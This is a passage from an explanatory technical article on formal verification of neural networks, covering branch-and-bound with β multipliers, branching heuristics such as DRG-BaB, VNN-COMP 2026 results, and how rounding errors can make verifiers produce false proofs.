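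In both cases, the extra term is zero or negative on the subproblem, so any lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. In the backward pass, β changes only the neuron's coefficient. Gradient ascent can therefore improve the β's together with the α-CROWN slopes.

In the running example, we can treat z₁ = x as a hidden pre-activation and split it at zero. The input still ranges over [−1, 1].

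| Condition | Interval used for z₂ | Bound with β = 0 | Best β | Bound with best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | [−0.5, 1.5] | −0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | [−0.5, 1.5] | −1.40 | 1.25 | −0.15 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.40 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | [0.5, 1.5] | −0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

With the old interval for z₂, the best multipliers still give −0.15, the same bound as before the cut. The loss at x = 0 comes from the second neuron's chord, which a cut on the first neuron does not change by itself. The cut proves the property only after the verifier also recomputes the range of z₂ under the new condition. Recomputing ranges in every subproblem tightens the bounds but takes time, so the verifier can process fewer subproblems.

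GenBaB, by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU. One can split [l, u] at any point p, use a separate envelope on each side, and include the split condition in the bound through a Lagrangian term β(z − p). Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU, but a curved activation has no obvious split point. For tanh on [−1, 2], the largest gap between the function and its envelope is 0.40. Splitting at 0 reduces it to 0.28, and splitting at 0.5 reduces it to 0.14. For a product xy, halving either variable's interval halves the largest gap.

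### Choosing which neuron to cut

The choice of split matters because a good one can let the verifier settle both subproblems immediately, while a useless one doubles the work. A common rule, BaBSR, uses the relaxation to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. FSB tries out promising splits and compares the resulting bounds, which takes more time per decision. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes DRG-BaB, a rule that uses the point where the relaxation fails.

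The backward pass ends with an affine lower bound on the margin, and one corner of the input box minimises it. DRG-BaB computes each neuron's pre-activation at that corner and measures the gap between the chord and the ReLU there. If a neuron's coefficient is negative, its score is this gap times the coefficient's absolute value. Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because the search over slopes can already adjust their lower lines, whereas only a cut can change a chord.

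Suppose two neurons have equal negative coefficients and the intervals [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. If their pre-activations at the corner are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2. The rule therefore splits the second neuron, although a rule based on interval width would split the first.

In the running example, the scores can't be used to choose a neuron to split. With the best slopes, the final line is flat at −0.15, so every x minimises it, but the formula always picks an end of [−1, 1]. Both chords touch their ReLUs at both ends, so every score is zero. At the linear program's minimiser, x = 0, the second neuron has a gap of 0.25. Splitting that neuron at x = −0.5 gives bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, which proves the property.

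Li and colleagues built the rule into the verifier α,β-CROWN. The table shows the mean number of branches and the mean time per property.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

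DRG-BaB is faster on average than BaBSR on two networks and slower on the other two. FSB needs the fewest branches on all four and the least time on three. A few hard properties dominate these averages, since the median number of branches is at most 52 for every rule and network. The paper's ablation gives stronger support for ignoring neurons with positive coefficients. On the Deep network, a version that also counted their gaps needed 976 branches on average, compared with 9 for the version that ignored them.

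### How many pieces a proof needs

Joint relaxations can reduce the number of pieces. Mao and colleagues compare two versions of branch and bound that split neurons at zero until the bounds on every piece are guaranteed to be exact. With single-neuron relaxations, the procedure stops splitting a piece only when all its neurons are stable. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, it can stop once the piece and its images in successive layers are convex polytopes, even if some neurons are still unstable.

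Mao and colleagues count the closed pieces under the worst order of cuts and prove that the joint relaxation never needs more of them than the single-neuron relaxation. The two counts are equal when no neuron is unstable. In one of their examples, the joint relaxation needs exponentially fewer pieces than DeepPoly.

For the running example, the single-neuron version needs three pieces, [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1]. The joint version needs only one, because it computes the exact output range [0.1, 1.1] on the whole interval.

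The theorem concerns the number of pieces, not computing time, and one joint bound for a wide layer can take longer to compute than thousands of fast ones. The theorem also requires exact bounds on every piece. A proof only needs positive bounds, however, so a verifier can stop splitting once the bound on every piece is positive, as happened with the single-neuron relaxation after one split at x = 0.

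### The 2026 competition

The best current measure of these methods is an annual competition that runs all the tools on comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 properties across 24 benchmarks in the main track. A tool receives 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

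α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck's developers created it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues note that the leading methods run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside branch and bound.

SuperSimple is a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting accounts for only part of this difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks exclude properties that CROWN can prove.

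α,β-CROWN also refuted 1,182 properties and left 208 undecided. Most of the undecided ones come from a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image networks with a short time limit (CORA) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
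| Hard cases from certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Checking each aircraft property once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now decide all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

Certified training does not always make verification quick. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 14.33% of the test images for one wide CIFAR-10 network. The network's certified accuracy is 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

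On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's creators had already removed images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining set may not reveal unsound verifiers. The score alone therefore cannot show whether ACT has a much better method or a bug.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct method can produce a false proof, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so 10⁸ + 1 becomes 10⁸, and (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ evaluates to 0. If the true minimum margin is slightly negative, rounding error can make the computed lower bound positive.

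Rounding can invalidate the lines that bound an activation. For the ReLU on [−2, 1], a computer that keeps three decimal places stores the chord's slope, 1/3, as 0.333. The line 0.333(z + 2) then reaches only 0.999 at z = 1, where the ReLU is 1, so it is not an upper bound. Every slope has a valid upper line, so the program can keep the rounded slope and compute the intercept for it, rounding up, which gives 0.333z + 0.667. For a lower line, the program rounds the conjugate up, which lowers the intercept.

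Errors in pre-activation bounds are more dangerous. If a neuron's true lower limit is −10⁻⁹ but the computed limit is 0, the verifier treats the neuron as always active and leaves out its inactive state. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

If a program cannot choose the rounding direction on its hardware, it can instead widen each interval by a proven error limit. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, added in any order, the error is at most roughly n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, that factor is about 0.0002.

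Linear programming solvers add another error, because they accept dual solutions that satisfy their constraints only approximately. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed in 2004 how to obtain a safe bound from such a solution. Suppose the program minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with every variable in a finite interval. Take the solver's multipliers y, replace any negative ones by zero, and compute the residual r = c − Aᵀy. Every feasible x then satisfies

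c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + r·x.

The smallest value of r·x over the intervals is easy to compute, and adding it to y·b gives a valid bound for any y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding in r and in the final sum. This is weak duality again, but it includes r·x instead of assuming it is zero.

In the running example's linear program, the exact multipliers are 1 for the second neuron's chord, 1.25 for y₁ ≥ 0 and 0.75 for y₁ ≥ x. If the solver returns 1.2501 and 0.7499 for the last two, x has a residual of −0.0001. Ignoring this residual gives a bound of −0.15, but the safe bound is −0.1501. The correction is larger with many inputs. If 3,072 inputs range over [0, 1] and each has a residual of −10⁻⁶, ignoring the residuals can overstate the bound by 0.003.

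All these repairs apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, and its results can depend on the machine. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that were counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They published one ranking that tolerated small errors and one that did not, and only fifth and sixth place differed between the two. A proof about the deployed program also has to allow for the rounding error in each of the network's own operations.

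Under the 2026 rules, counterexamples outside the input set no longer count. Relaxing the set changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one. If an input lies in the set but its output misses the violation threshold by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that input to penalise another tool's proof.

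### Testing verifiers on properties with known answers

Comparing tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates the output range from samples and local searches, so its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised only two answers.

Benchmarks with known answers are a stricter test. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer. A counterexample must hit its output thresholds exactly, so even a tiny rounding error in a bound can lead to a false proof. Four tools decided all 100 properties correctly, while CORA received one penalty and SuperSimple received 14.

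SoundnessBench contains properties with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. On its 60 properties, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and received one penalty. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 properties without a penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

The organisers also penalise tools that report a violation without a valid counterexample, so not all of these penalties are for false proofs. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out.

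Another test needs little computation and no known answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the computed values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside them reveals an error, but passing the test does not prove that the bounds are correct. A stronger safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is to require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof could consist of the tree of cuts and the multipliers for each closed piece.

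### Checking a claimed proof

Someone judging a claimed proof can ask:

- Do the network file, input set and margin match the system and the property in the claim, including any rescaling of the inputs?
- Do the closed pieces cover the whole input set, and does each have a positive bound?
- Are the pre-activation bounds valid on each piece, with rounding errors included?
- Does the final bound come from a safe evaluation of the multipliers, or only from a solver's reported optimum?
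- Is the bound large enough to cover the rounding errors of the deployed network?
- How did this version of the verifier perform on false properties with hidden counterexamples?
- Can an independent program check the result?
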